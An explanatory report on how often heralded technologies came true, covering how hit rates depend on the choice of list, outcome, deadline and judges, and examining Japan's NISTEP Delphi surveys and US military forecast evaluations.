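# How often technologies heralded as transformative went on to transform society

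## What has to be fixed before such a rate can be counted?

A heralded technology is one that a dated, published source named in advance as likely to matter greatly. Governments have compiled lists of such technologies by polling experts, futurists have described them in books, some magazines print a new list every year, and consulting firms plot them on charts. Many of the lists are now old enough to check, and researchers have marked each entry in some of them as right or wrong. The share that came true is the list's hit rate. Hit rates run from about one sixth to nearly three quarters, and at least some of that spread comes from how people counted. This makes them hard to use for judging a claim that a new technology, currently artificial intelligence, will change the world.

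### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of cases in a group, called the reference class, that had a given outcome. Somebody has to choose the class before the rate can be calculated. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* points out that people often treat the two as the same thing.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a textbook for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox, who had just given an optimistic estimate himself, recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Those teams are the reference class, and the 40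 percent is a base rate of failure. Fox also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average, so the sensible forecast was the base rate, adjusted a little for the worse.

The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the comparison a fluke and rests his case on the general claim that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. That claim depends heavily on how the class is chosen, and Fox's consisted of whatever teams he happened to remember.

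By the time the book was ready, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it. Whether the project succeeded depends on which outcome is meant, and the same is true of technologies. *Arrival* means the technology exists and does what the forecast said it would do, however few people use it. *Adoption* means a large share of the intended users use it routinely. *Transformation* means it changes how a society lives or works, on a scale visible in history or in economic statistics.

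Anyone counting such a rate first has to settle which list of technologies to use, what outcome counts as success, by what date it must happen, and who decides whether it did.

### Which list

The choice of list can greatly change the result. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) scored forecasts from 16 documents chosen by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization it was written for. Under one scoring rule, 19 of 28 forecasts in a NASA outlook on space succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 in a 1964 study from RAND, the American research institute.

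The rate also depends on which forecasts can be verified. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts, found 761 clear enough to assess, and verified 435. It lacked the time or good evidence to verify the rest. If evidence is easier to find for things that happened than for things that didn't, the success rate among those 435 overstates the forecasters' accuracy by an unknown amount.

A hit rate doesn't count technologies that no forecaster thought of, so a list of forecasts can score perfectly and still miss the most important invention of its period. Gordon and Helmer (1964) conceded in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, the RAND study just mentioned, that their method could not be expected to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

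Gordon and Helmer used a *Delphi survey*, and so did the governments behind many of the later national lists. The organizers give experts a questionnaire in two or more rounds and show them the group's earlier answers before each new round. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates this feedback procedure to his work with Helmer in 1953. The experts answer anonymously, and the organizers control what they hear about one another's views. A statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion. This design keeps a dominant talker from swaying the group and weakens the pressure to conform.

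In the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and sent each of six panels four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first proposed inventions, which the organizers reduced to 49 items. Panel members then divided each item's probability among a series of future periods, and the organizers used these figures to calculate the year by which each member thought the item was as likely as not to have happened. For reliable weather forecasts, the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers lay between 1972 and 1988. In later rounds the organizers announced any consensus and asked dissenters for their reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes the same step, in which respondents outside the middle half defend their answers or revise them.

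Opinions converge under this treatment. The middle half of the answers on chemical control over heredity narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015. Closer agreement does not make the answers more accurate, and Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that their sharper wording of the questions had narrowed the range.

A date of this kind also determines what hit rate to expect. If each expert gives the year by which an item has an even chance of arriving, about half of a well-calibrated panel's items should arrive by the median dates. The same hit rate would be a poor result for the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who called the 100 innovations in their 1967 book *The Year 2000* "very likely", as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

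### Which outcome

Whether a forecast was correct sometimes depends on its wording. Mullins uses flying cars as an example. A prediction that they would exist by 2010 was right, because engineers had developed them by then, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by 2010 was wrong. They are still not commonplace.

Most lists mix different kinds of outcome. Kahn and Wiener's 100 items include "pervasive business use of computers", which is a claim about adoption, and human hibernation for hours or days, which one successful clinic would arguably satisfy. A single percentage for the whole list counts both kinds together.

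It is harder to tell whether an entry predicts transformation, because list-makers tend to imply it without stating it. In Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the sociologist Daniel Bell recalled that technology magazines of the early 1940s had promised wonders from "fractional horsepower", meaning very small electric motors, which would lighten everyone's burdens. The magazines were right that the motors would arrive, but Bell noted that the motors had ended up in such things as electric toothbrushes and carving knives, and he evidently thought the promised transformation had not happened. One could answer that small motors also run refrigerators and washing machines, which did change how households live. People can therefore agree that a technology arrived and still disagree about whether it was transformative.

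Some evidence suggests that the gap is general. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Counting only those that had come true would have given a lower figure.

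### By what date

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event fell within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 passes if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A technology that arrived before 1997 counts as a failure, just like one that never arrived. The window also widens with the forecast period, from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year one. Mullins found similar success rates for forecasts of ten years (34 percent) and of more than twenty (36 percent), but the longer forecasts had much wider windows.

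Some assessors grade forecasts before the date they refer to. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) reports grades for 107 statements about the year 2025 that a team had written for clients about 15 years earlier. The top grade is "already happening", and the next is "coming soon", meaning closer to the time of grading than to 2025. A grade of "coming soon" is itself a forecast that someone would have to check.

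A forecast that has not come true yet has not necessarily failed. Human hibernation failed as a forecast for the year 2000, but the claim that people will hibernate some day remains open. Statisticians call a case *censored* when observation stops before the outcome is known. The standard example is a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. The doctors know that she has survived so far, but not how much longer she will live.

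Some heralded technologies have not yet transformed society but still might. Counting them all as misses makes the rate of eventual success too low, since some will succeed later. The more tempting mistake is to leave them out, which makes the rate too high. A technology can succeed in any year, but without a deadline it can never be declared a failure, so nearly all the settled cases will be successes. The cleanest practice is to count the share that had transformed society by a stated year and to report that year with the figure.

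### Who judges

Richard Albright's 2002 assessment of the Kahn and Wiener list, which Muehlhauser summarizes, separated open cases from failures. Eight experts independently rated each entry from 1 to 5. The labels were "Bingo" and "Okay" for predictions that had materialized, "Not Yet" for those that still might, "Oops" for those that were wrong, and "What?" for those that were baffling. Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an entry as accurate if the average was 2 or lower.

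Averaging the judges' labels can give odd results. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 17/8, or 2.125, and the entry fails, although seven of the eight think the technology has arrived. If six judges say "Bingo" and two say "What?", the average is exactly 2, and the entry passes. Muehlhauser grants that ranked labels should not, strictly speaking, be averaged, but guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture. That may well be true for the total, but averaging decides whether an entry near the cutoff passes.

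The judges also differed greatly in how many entries they accepted. They agreed most on plainly worded ones, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least on ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Judges can't separate "Not Yet" from "Oops" by checking the record alone, because "Not Yet" is itself a new prediction. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back at the RAND study, lists control of gravity among the clear misses. Strictly, it just hasn't happened yet, and calling it a miss depends on the judge's view of physics.

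Mullins had researchers judge the forecasts from documents instead of using a panel, and normally required two independent sources for each verdict. This reduced the role of personal judgment but did not eliminate it, since about 41 percent of the verified forecasts needed moderate or heavy interpretation. One RAND forecast was that the military would be using a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. But the bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the researchers had to guess whether the experts had predicted something that already existed or meant something else.

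### One list, many rates

Suppose that in 1990 a magazine promised ten technologies by 2010. The technologies and dates below are invented.

| Technology | Arrived | Widely adopted | Transformed society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless pocket purse | 2001 | 2008 | 2021 |
| Seawater-fed crops | 2003 | 2009 | – |
| Self-mending road surface | 2005 | 2018 | – |
| Wall-sized paper screen | 2006 | 2016 | – |
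| Hospital courier robot | 2008 | 2022 | – |
| Printed replacement skin | 2009 | – | – |
| Ceramic car engine | 2013 | – | – |
| Pocket-sized blood laboratory | 2019 | – | – |
| Weather made to order | – | – | – |
| Months-long human hibernation | – | – | – |
| **Share by 2010** | **60%** | **20%** | **0%** |
| **Share by 2025** | **80%** | **50%** | **10%** |

From the same table, an admirer of the magazine can correctly report that 80 percent of its predictions came true, and a sceptic can correctly report that none of the ten had transformed anything by the promised date.

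Other scoring rules give different rates. Under Mullins's 30 percent rule, the window for a twenty-year forecast runs from 2004 to 2016, so five arrivals count and the rate is 50 percent. The pocket purse, the only entry that transformed society, arrived too early to be counted. A scorer in 2025 who excludes the two technologies that haven't arrived, because they still might, gets eight out of eight. The share that transformed society is one in ten of the technologies on the list but one in eight of those that arrived, so readers need to know which group a figure for transformation refers to.

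Open cases affect the last column most, because three of the ten technologies came into wide use only in 2016 or later. If a technology in wide use takes another decade or two to change a society, the 10 percent counted in 2025 is an early figure.

### What the lists were for

Scorers have used national expert surveys, futurists' lists, magazines' annual lists and consultants' charts, which were compiled for different purposes. Fred Iklé, writing in the same issue of Daedalus as Bell, argued that one cannot judge predictions without asking what they are for, as some guide action and others entertain. He also pointed out that a prediction can be true but worthless. For example, one of the forecasts that Mullins's team extracted was that most of the world's population would still be Asian in 2000. A list-maker who wants a high hit rate can include many such forecasts, while a magazine that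 wants readers has reason to avoid them.

Kahn and Wiener denied that their book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser replies that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions, and he seems right to hold them to those statements.

The objection has more force for Japan's national surveys, which the government has run about every five years since around 1970. Cuhls (2016) explains in *Shaping the Future* that they served to build a common view of priorities and to guide industry, and calls it nonsense to evaluate them as predictions. If a ministry reads the survey, decides against a technology and stops supporting it, the survey has served its purpose, but its hit rate falls. A survey can also raise its own hit rate. In 1972, government ministries signalled to companies that they should back the fax machine because of the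 survey results.

Cuhls argues persuasively against grading the surveys by their hit rates. A base rate, however, measures how often a technology arrived after a panel of this kind had named it, so the panel's motives don't matter. Ministry support still does. Cases like the fax machine, which ministries pushed, are evidence about technologies with such support, and a rate built from them may be too high for technologies without it.

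## What became of the technologies in Japan's national surveys?

Japan's national surveys are an unusually good series for this count. Yokoo writes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) that no other country has run such a series without a break. Yokoo works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the part of Japan's science ministry that has run the surveys since the fifth. The twelfth has about 836 topics and looks ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's call for experts to take part, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

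Each survey uses two Delphi rounds and looks about 30 years ahead. Each topic in a survey is a single forecast statement, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and its predicted year is the median of the experts' answers. The first five surveys were published in 1971 (644 topics), 1977 (656), 1982 (800), 1987 (1,071) and 1992 (1,149). They had 4,320 topics in total but covered fewer technologies, because many topics recur. For example, a system for smoothing city traffic appears in all five surveys.

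Each topic is normally worded as a prediction that one of four stages will be reached: elucidation (scientists explain a phenomenon), development of a technology, practical use, or diffusion (the technology spreads). Development and practical use roughly correspond to what this report calls arrival, and diffusion is close to adoption, but none of the four stages amounts to transformation.

### How the panels graded the topics

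NISTEP graded the first five surveys at the end of 2009, while it was preparing the ninth. It had already set up twelve panels, each with a leader and about ten members, to write the new topics, and it divided the old topics among them by subject. Yokoo's Japanese original (2010), *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*, explains that members examined the topics in their area and the panel settled each grade by discussion. The method and the counts are in an appendix to NISTEP's report on the ninth survey, *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査* (2010).

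A topic counted as fully realized if what it described had come about by 2009. It counted as partially realized in any of three situations:

- it contained several things, and one had happened while another had not;
- it used words with no number attached, so that a judge could read it either way;
- some part of what it demanded had happened.

The panels marked everything else "not realized" and chose a reason from a short list.

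The 2009 panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. A topic forecast for 1983 that came true in 2008 therefore counts as a full success. NISTEP had also graded the first four surveys in 2004, and it kept every "realized" grade from that round without review, so the 2009 panels could upgrade an old topic to full success but could not downgrade one that already had that grade.

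The choice of which topics to count matters more. NISTEP mistakenly left out censored cases, the unrealized topics whose predicted year lay after 2009, but kept topics with equally late dates if they had already come true, even in part. In the life sciences, the fifth survey had 46 topics dated 2010 or later. The panels judged 29 of them at least partly realized, so NISTEP counted those as successes and dropped the other 17.

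### The results after 20 years and in 2009

*科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, a study by the Institute for Future Engineering (a Japanese research foundation), compiles the grades that each survey received about 20 years later, or 17 or 18 years after publication. All grades in the table are percentages, and the last two columns come from NISTEP's counts at the end of 2009.

| Survey | Topics | Fully, ~20 years on | Partly, ~20 years on | Not, ~20 years on | Fully, 2009 | Partly, 2009 |
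|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| 1977 | 656 | 21 | 63 | 16 | 29 | 40 |
| 1982 | 800 | 20 | 51 | 29 | 25 | 49 |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16 | 55 | 29 | 17 | 52 |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 10 | 60 |
| **Pooled (arithmetic)** | **4,320** | **18** | **53** | **29** | **21** | **49** |

Pooling the surveys' 20-year results, with each survey weighted by its number of topics, shows that about 18 percent of the topics had come fully true and about 71 percent at least partly true. NISTEP's much-repeated figure of 70 percent includes topics that came only partly true, which made up three quarters of the successes at the 20-year mark.

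The 2009 counts look much the same. Of the 4,052 topics NISTEP counted, the panels found 864 fully realized, 1,984 partially and 1,204 not at all. NISTEP left out another 268, including 154 from the fifth survey. Counting those 268 as not realized by 2009 lowers the share at least partly realized only from 70 to 66 percent overall, but from 69 to 60 percent for the fifth survey. That survey was the newest, and many of its forecasts were not yet due.

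Yokoo observes that the share of full successes grows with time, while the share of failures stays at about 30 percent. This fits the first survey reasonably well, since its full successes rose from 28 to 35 percent between 1989 and 2009, but it doesn't fit the second. Assessors judged 84 percent of the 1977 topics at least partly realized in 1994, but only 69 percent in 2009. Realized technologies seldom disappear on that scale, so the drop probably reflects a change in how the topics were assessed. The later judges may have been stricter about what counts as partial. Or the 1994 assessors may have left out unrealized topics that were not yet due, as NISTEP did in 2009, and those topics were counted as failures once their dates had passed.

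The share of these topics that had arrived after 20 years lies somewhere between 18 and 71 percent, depending on how many partial successes count as arrivals. Some surely should, such as a device that exists and works but isn't as cheap as the topic specified, while others shouldn't on any reasonable reading. The grades alone can't narrow the range.

### Fields

NISTEP reports that topics close to daily life, in fields such as environment, safety and medicine, have high realization rates when partial realization is included. Information and communication topics have the highest rates when only full realization counts. Transport and energy topics generally have low rates. The grades for the 1987 survey, again as percentages at the end of 2009, show how much the ranking depends on the measure.

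| Field (1987 survey) | Fully | Partly | At least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Environment | 3 | 90 | 93 |
| Communication | 49 | 25 | 74 |
| Health and medicine | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Information, electronics and software | 37 | 29 | 66 |
| Space | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Energy | 18 | 24 | 42 |

Environment ranks second among the survey's fields when partly realized topics are included, but last when only fully realized topics count. About half of communication's topics were fully realized, yet its share of topics at least partly realized is almost 20 points lower than environment's. The fifth survey shows the same pattern. In communication, 34 percent of topics were fully realized and 67 percent at least partly, compared with 7 and 87 percent in the life sciences.

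Nearly all the environmental topics were realized in part, but almost none in full. The difference from communications probably comes largely from how topics are worded in each field. A communications topic names a device and often a data rate, so a judge can check whether anyone sells it. Topics about pollution or public safety tend to describe conditions that can be partly met, and by 2009 they usually had been met to some degree.

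### Type of topic and importance

The share of topics fully realized about 20 years later fell with every survey, from 28 percent to 10 percent. The Institute for Future Engineering looked for an explanation in the changing mix of topics. Elucidation topics grew from 1 percent of the first survey to 6 percent of the fifth, and diffusion topics grew from 19 to 27 percent. Diffusion topics often end up as partial successes because a technology's spread depends on social conditions and judges find it hard to say when it has spread enough.

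That is probably right about diffusion topics, but it can't explain most of the fall. Development and practical-use topics made up 80 percent of the first survey and 67 percent of the fifth. The explanation is strongest if every full success in the first survey was of one of these two kinds, which would put their success rate at 28/80, or 35 percent. At that rate, a little over 23 percent of the fifth survey's topics would have fully succeeded (35 percent of 67), but only 10 percent did.

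A shift away from short-term topics looks like a more promising explanation for the decline. The institute sorted topics by how soon the experts expected them to happen, and short-term ones fell from 24 percent of the first survey to under 2 percent of the fifth. If nearly all the short-term topics came fully true and few of the others did, this shift alone could account for the whole decline. The later surveys would then have covered harder topics, and the experts need not have become worse at forecasting. Stricter judges may also have contributed, since a different group graded each survey after 20 years.

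NISTEP finds that the topics experts thought most important did better than the rest in all five surveys, and explains this by the priority that people gave to important work. The difference is fairly small. On the importance index built from the experts' original ratings, fully realized topics average 65.5, partially realized ones 67.2 and unrealized ones 61.6.

The topics that came only partly true had the highest average importance. Giving important topics priority can't easily explain that order, since priority should favor full success most. Important topics may be broader. Defeating a disease, for example, matters more than improving a component, and it is also the sort of aim that people achieve in part.

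The institute grants that few topics from the fifth survey had come fully true, but argues from the same data that those few were better successes than the first survey's because all of them were important. Its own averages give this little support, since fully realized topics scored 65.3 in the fifth survey and 66.7 in the first.

### Why topics failed

When a panel marked a topic "not realized", it could give technical difficulty, social obstacles, cost, a rival technology or low need as the reason. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall and grew more common over time. In medicine and health, it accounted for more than 75 percent of the failures across the five surveys. The first two surveys had more topics with a social aspect, and panels more often attributed the failure of those topics to social obstacles or low need.

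The technical failures include some of the most important topics on the 1992 list. Experts expected an HIV vaccine in 2003, treatments that stop cancer from spreading in 2007, and wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors in 2008. The expected date for the cancer treatments moved later with each new survey. Nobody could yet produce any of these results at any price, so they are fairly easy to classify as failures.

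Cost comes up most often in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans. Experts in the 1992 survey expected economically viable mining of deep-sea minerals by 2006, power stations running on gasified coal by 2005, and wide medical use of a tunable free-electron laser by 2007. The machinery for some of these may well have worked by 2009, but they counted as failures because the forecasts were for practical or widespread use. An assessor who checked only whether the technology worked might have passed them.

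Social obstacles prevented some developments that engineers could largely have achieved, including permanent disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste, forecast for 2009, and organ transplantation at rates close to those of Europe and the United States, forecast for 2001. In 1987 the experts also expected that by 2000 about one percent of the construction cost of Japan's public buildings would go to appearance and harmony with the surroundings. That forecast hardly belongs in a count of technologies because it is about budgets.

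Rival technologies were a bigger cause of failure in communication than in any other field. According to Yokoo's Japanese original, they accounted for about 30 percent of the failed communication topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. An international ISDN network (a digital telephone system that also carried data), optical cards for storing books, and car navigation based on a fiber-optic gyrocompass all lost to other technologies. The named technologies failed, but the need behind them was real, and people now routinely navigate and exchange data across borders. A tally of topics counts such cases the same way as the HIV vaccine, though someone asking whether a heralded *change* took place would want to separate the two.

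The low-need topics include voice-input programming (expected in 1996), a 50% increase in rice yields (1998) and electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signal (2001). Yokoo notes that the experts had tended to rate such topics low in importance from the start, and suggests that these technologies may never have been much needed.

The panels had to simplify to fit these categories. For the topic of raising average five-year cancer survival above 70 percent, they recorded technical, social and cost problems together. Cost and technical difficulty also overlap, since a process often costs too much because nobody has yet made it efficient.

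### How little it takes to be partially realized

One topic in the 1992 survey was the development of artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, with a median predicted date of 2017. At the end of 2009 a panel graded it partially realized, and Yokoo lists it among the topics that came true more than five years early.

It's hard to see why the panel judged this topic partially realized. The topic contains only one thing, so the grade can't mean that one part succeeded and another failed. The other two routes to the grade both depend on what "mimics" means. On a loose reading, any program built from simplified artificial neurons qualifies, but researchers had built such programs decades before 1992, so the topic would already have been realized when the survey was written. On a strict reading, a machine must reproduce the brain's thought process, and nobody could have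 checked that in 2009 because scientists did not yet understand the process. The same survey had a separate topic on clarifying the link between thought and the activity of neurons, and the panel judged that only partially realized as well.

The grade therefore establishes very little. A panel could have given it in 1992 or in 2009, and a panel that read the topic loosely would probably have given it in 2009 under almost any plausible course of events.

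Yokoo's list of early successes contains thirteen topics from the 1992 survey, and the panels had graded all of them partially realized. One is tourist trips around the Earth by spaceship, which is defensible because a few private customers had paid to go into orbit by 2009. Another is explaining the mechanism of individual aging and applying that knowledge to anti-aging therapy. The strangest topic predicted that people would balance the Earth's heat budget through natural energy, less waste heat and less accumulation of heat in the atmosphere. Some effort of each kind was certainly under way in 2009, but the heat budget was not in balance.

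The panels' leniency matters more because they applied it unevenly at least once. The 1971 and 1977 surveys predicted a comprehensive traffic control system, giving smooth and uniform flow, in cities of more than a million people. The 1982 version was harder to meet because it required wide use of such a system in cities of more than half a million. Yokoo marks only the 1982 version as partially realized and presents the other two as unrealized. These ratings are inconsistent, because the easier version must have been at least partially realized if the harder one was.

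Topics that specify a number leave less room for judgment about how much is enough. The 1971 survey predicted solar cell materials that convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, which the panels could mark as realized. The 1987 and 1992 surveys specified the same efficiency for large cells made of amorphous silicon (a cheap, non-crystalline form), and the panels could mark that topic as unrealized.

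These selected examples don't show that most of the 1,984 partial grades are as weak as the one for artificial intelligence. Many are probably for real devices that fell short on price or scale. But the published totals combine both kinds, and separating them would require grading the topics again.

### The 2022 reassessment

NISTEP later commissioned something similar for newer topics. The Institute for Future Engineering's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022) covers 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and relies much more on documents. In August 2023, NISTEP published its own report on how topics had fared after 20 years, Kurogi and Yokoo's *科学技術の中長期展望に対する評価*.

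The set combined 1,065 topics from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had marked unrealized. Where the seventh survey had taken over a topic from the sixth and raised its target, the institute used the more demanding version. Using the harder targets and including only unrealized topics from the fifth survey should both lower the success rate.

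The institute first sorted the topics into fields and gave each topic a provisional grade. Its staff then searched press releases, news articles and other open sources for evidence behind the grades. When they could not settle a topic objectively, they asked NISTEP's network of experts about it in an online questionnaire, which mostly covered topics provisionally graded unrealized or unclear. Specialists with experience in technology forecasting made the final decisions in interviews and in meetings for each field.

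About 70 percent of the topics were rated fully or partially realized, nearly the same share as in 2009. Because this assessment had better evidence and a less favorable set of topics, the similar result gives some reason to think that the 2009 panels were not simply being generous from memory.

The agreement doesn't remove the difficulty with partial grades, because the institute kept the old definition almost unchanged. A topic could still count as partially realized if its terms were unclear but it had come true "to some extent". Finding documents helps to establish that a device exists, but not to decide how closely a program must resemble a brain to count as realized. The institute's summary also gives only the combined rate, so readers can't tell from it whether full successes were nearer to 10 percent or 30.

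### The case for the surveys

Yokoo thinks the results show that the surveys are reliable up to a point. The organizers sometimes include mutually exclusive technologies as alternative futures, or very ambitious topics to explore a direction. A perfect score was therefore never possible, and Yokoo considers 70 percent a good result for such a list. Some of the forecasts were also impressive. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels, and each of the first five surveys had topics on services delivered over a network, long before most people had heard of the internet.

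Yokoo also acknowledges that a median hides the opinion of a far-sighted minority, that important technologies may never have made the lists, and that the surveys are especially poor at anticipating breakthroughs. For example, just before the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become practical in 2015.

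The argument from 70 percent is weaker than it looks, because most of the successes are partial and there is nothing to compare the figure with. If someone had taken 1,000 technologies from Japanese companies' research plans in 1971, without asking experts for dates, perhaps 70 percent of those would also have come at least partly true by 2009. The panels that graded the old topics were also writing the new ones, so the graders were not outsiders. Ministries could also help a topic come true after the experts had endorsed it, as happened with the fax machine.

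A better argument for the surveys is that the experts could tell easier things from harder ones. NISTEP grouped the topics of the first three surveys by how far ahead the experts had placed them. By 2009, more than 80 percent of the topics expected within 15 years had come at least partly true, compared with about 70 percent of those expected in 16 to 20 years, about half of those expected in 21 to 25 years, and somewhat over 30 percent of those expected in 25 to 30 years. All the topics in one survey had the same number of years to come true, so the nearer ones did not do better merely because they had longer. Lenient grading alone would not produce so large a difference either.

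## Do other national surveys and military forecasts show the same rates?

Other countries ran similar surveys in the 1990s, and two of them reused Japan's topics. Germany's research ministry asked German experts about the topics in Japan's fifth survey and published the answers in August 1993, and France's ministry did the same in April 1995. *Japanese and German technology forecast survey* (Kuwahara, Taguchi and colleagues, 1995) reports that the German and Japanese experts expected the technologies to arrive at much the same dates, though they sometimes disagreed about which ones mattered.

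That agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both groups could have been wrong in the same way. Grading the German survey wouldn't add much either. It covers the same topics as the Japanese survey, and a technology that nobody had built by 2009 was missing in both countries. The results could differ only on topics that depend on a country's own policies or habits, such as nuclear waste disposal.

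Kuwahara and colleagues concede that some of the Japanese topics didn't suit German conditions, so Japan and Germany wrote their next list together. It had 132 topics on eight subjects, including solar cells, cancer and artificial intelligence. Britain ran its own programme and published the results at about the same time as France. All these reports appeared by 1995, far too early to include outcomes, so they give expected dates but no hit rates.

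Few sponsors go back to check how their forecasts turned out. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the people who made or funded even the most prominent long-range studies it looked at had apparently never checked the forecasts. Japan is an exception. South Korea has also officially evaluated its 1990s surveys, but the figures compared here don't include its results. The other large checks come from the American military and its contractors.

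### Military forecasts for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports one of the highest hit rates for forecasts over that horizon. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for descriptions of land warfare in 2020. They kept five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the findings of an Army study group, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements from these sources, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided".

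They left out statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and ones that could be checked only with secret information. They also removed caveats from the forecasts. A forecast that technology X might be available by 2020 if certain research went well became a statement that X would be available, so careful forecasters got no credit for hedging.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that met one of three conditions:

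- it had passed its tests and demonstrations (level 8 on the Defense Department's nine-level scale of technology readiness);
- it was on sale;
- it was in operational use, even experimentally.

Kott and Perconti chose not to measure adoption or impact, because armies often wait for a war before they buy a technology. They measured only whether a technology had arrived by 2020, by a fairly lenient standard and regardless of how early it came.

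Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements. Each worked alone and could skip statements outside his or her field, so each statement had between four and ten judges. Grades ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit in between. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade rather than the average, giving extra weight to the judges they thought knew most. Most judges gave half credit to the statement that a combat air platform would use a tilt-rotor, although the US Marines had been flying the tilt-rotor Osprey for about a decade. Perhaps the judges doubted that a transport aircraft is a combat platform.

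The average grade was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81 percent) scored at least 0.5. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 statements (89 percent) pointed to a line of research that had advanced and still attracted funding. The 89 percent is not the share of technologies that arrived, since fusion power would pass the same test today and nobody yet sells electricity from it.

Kott and Perconti returned to the subject in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) and put the accuracy of such forecasts at "76% or better", depending on the definition. Counting only entirely true statements gives a lower figure for the 2018 set, roughly 70 percent. Of its 81 statements, 59 scored above 0.5. Ten statements received partial credit, and seven of those scored exactly 0.5, so at most three of the 59 were only partly true. Between 56 and 59 statements were therefore entirely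 true.

That is still a good result, but some of the statements were easy. Five predicted that something would *not* happen, for example that battery-driven battlefield vehicles would not be available or that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s, so they would be correct if the technology failed. Two of the five, one about laser weapons and one about electromagnetic guns, contradict other statements on the list, so at least one statement in each pair had to be wrong. Another forecast, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had a stealthy cruise missile by then.

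The study's timing probably lowered the forecasters' scores. Kott and Perconti posted their results in July 2018, before the deadline for the forecasts they were scoring, and some of the Army group's forecasts were for 2025.

Kott and Perconti's hit rate may not carry over to the promises made for particular weapons, because most of the forecasters they studied were describing future wars for readers, not seeking funding for a program. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article on American weapons buying, attributes overoptimism partly to rivalry between the armed services and partly to program managers who misrepresent prospects to win resources.

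Accuracy differed sharply by field. The average grade was 0.50 for weapons fired at visible targets, about 0.66 for vehicles and for protection, and 0.95 for sensing. When Kott and Perconti combined the fields into two groups, the 38 statements about information (sensing, command, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. If a grade of 0.5 or more counts as a success, 36 of the 38 information statements succeeded, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in 200.

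The test assumes that the statements are independent, but many are not. Several of the information forecasts are versions of one idea, a shared live picture of the battlefield, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. The evidence for the difference is therefore weaker than the test suggests, though Albright had found a similar divide in Kahn and Wiener's list.

### The Tauri Group's database

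The Tauri Group, a consulting firm whose forecasting team later became part of Bryce, scored a much more varied set of forecasts for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results of the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. In a larger second round in 2012, the team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them fit to assess, and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The third round was Mullins's 2018 study for Open Philanthropy.

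Fye and colleagues used the 30 percent rule, under which a forecast fails if the event comes much too early or much too late. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts in that study succeeded when they looked ahead ten years or less, but only 14 percent did when they looked ahead eleven years or more. The longer forecasts did much worse even though the rule allowed them a wider margin of error.

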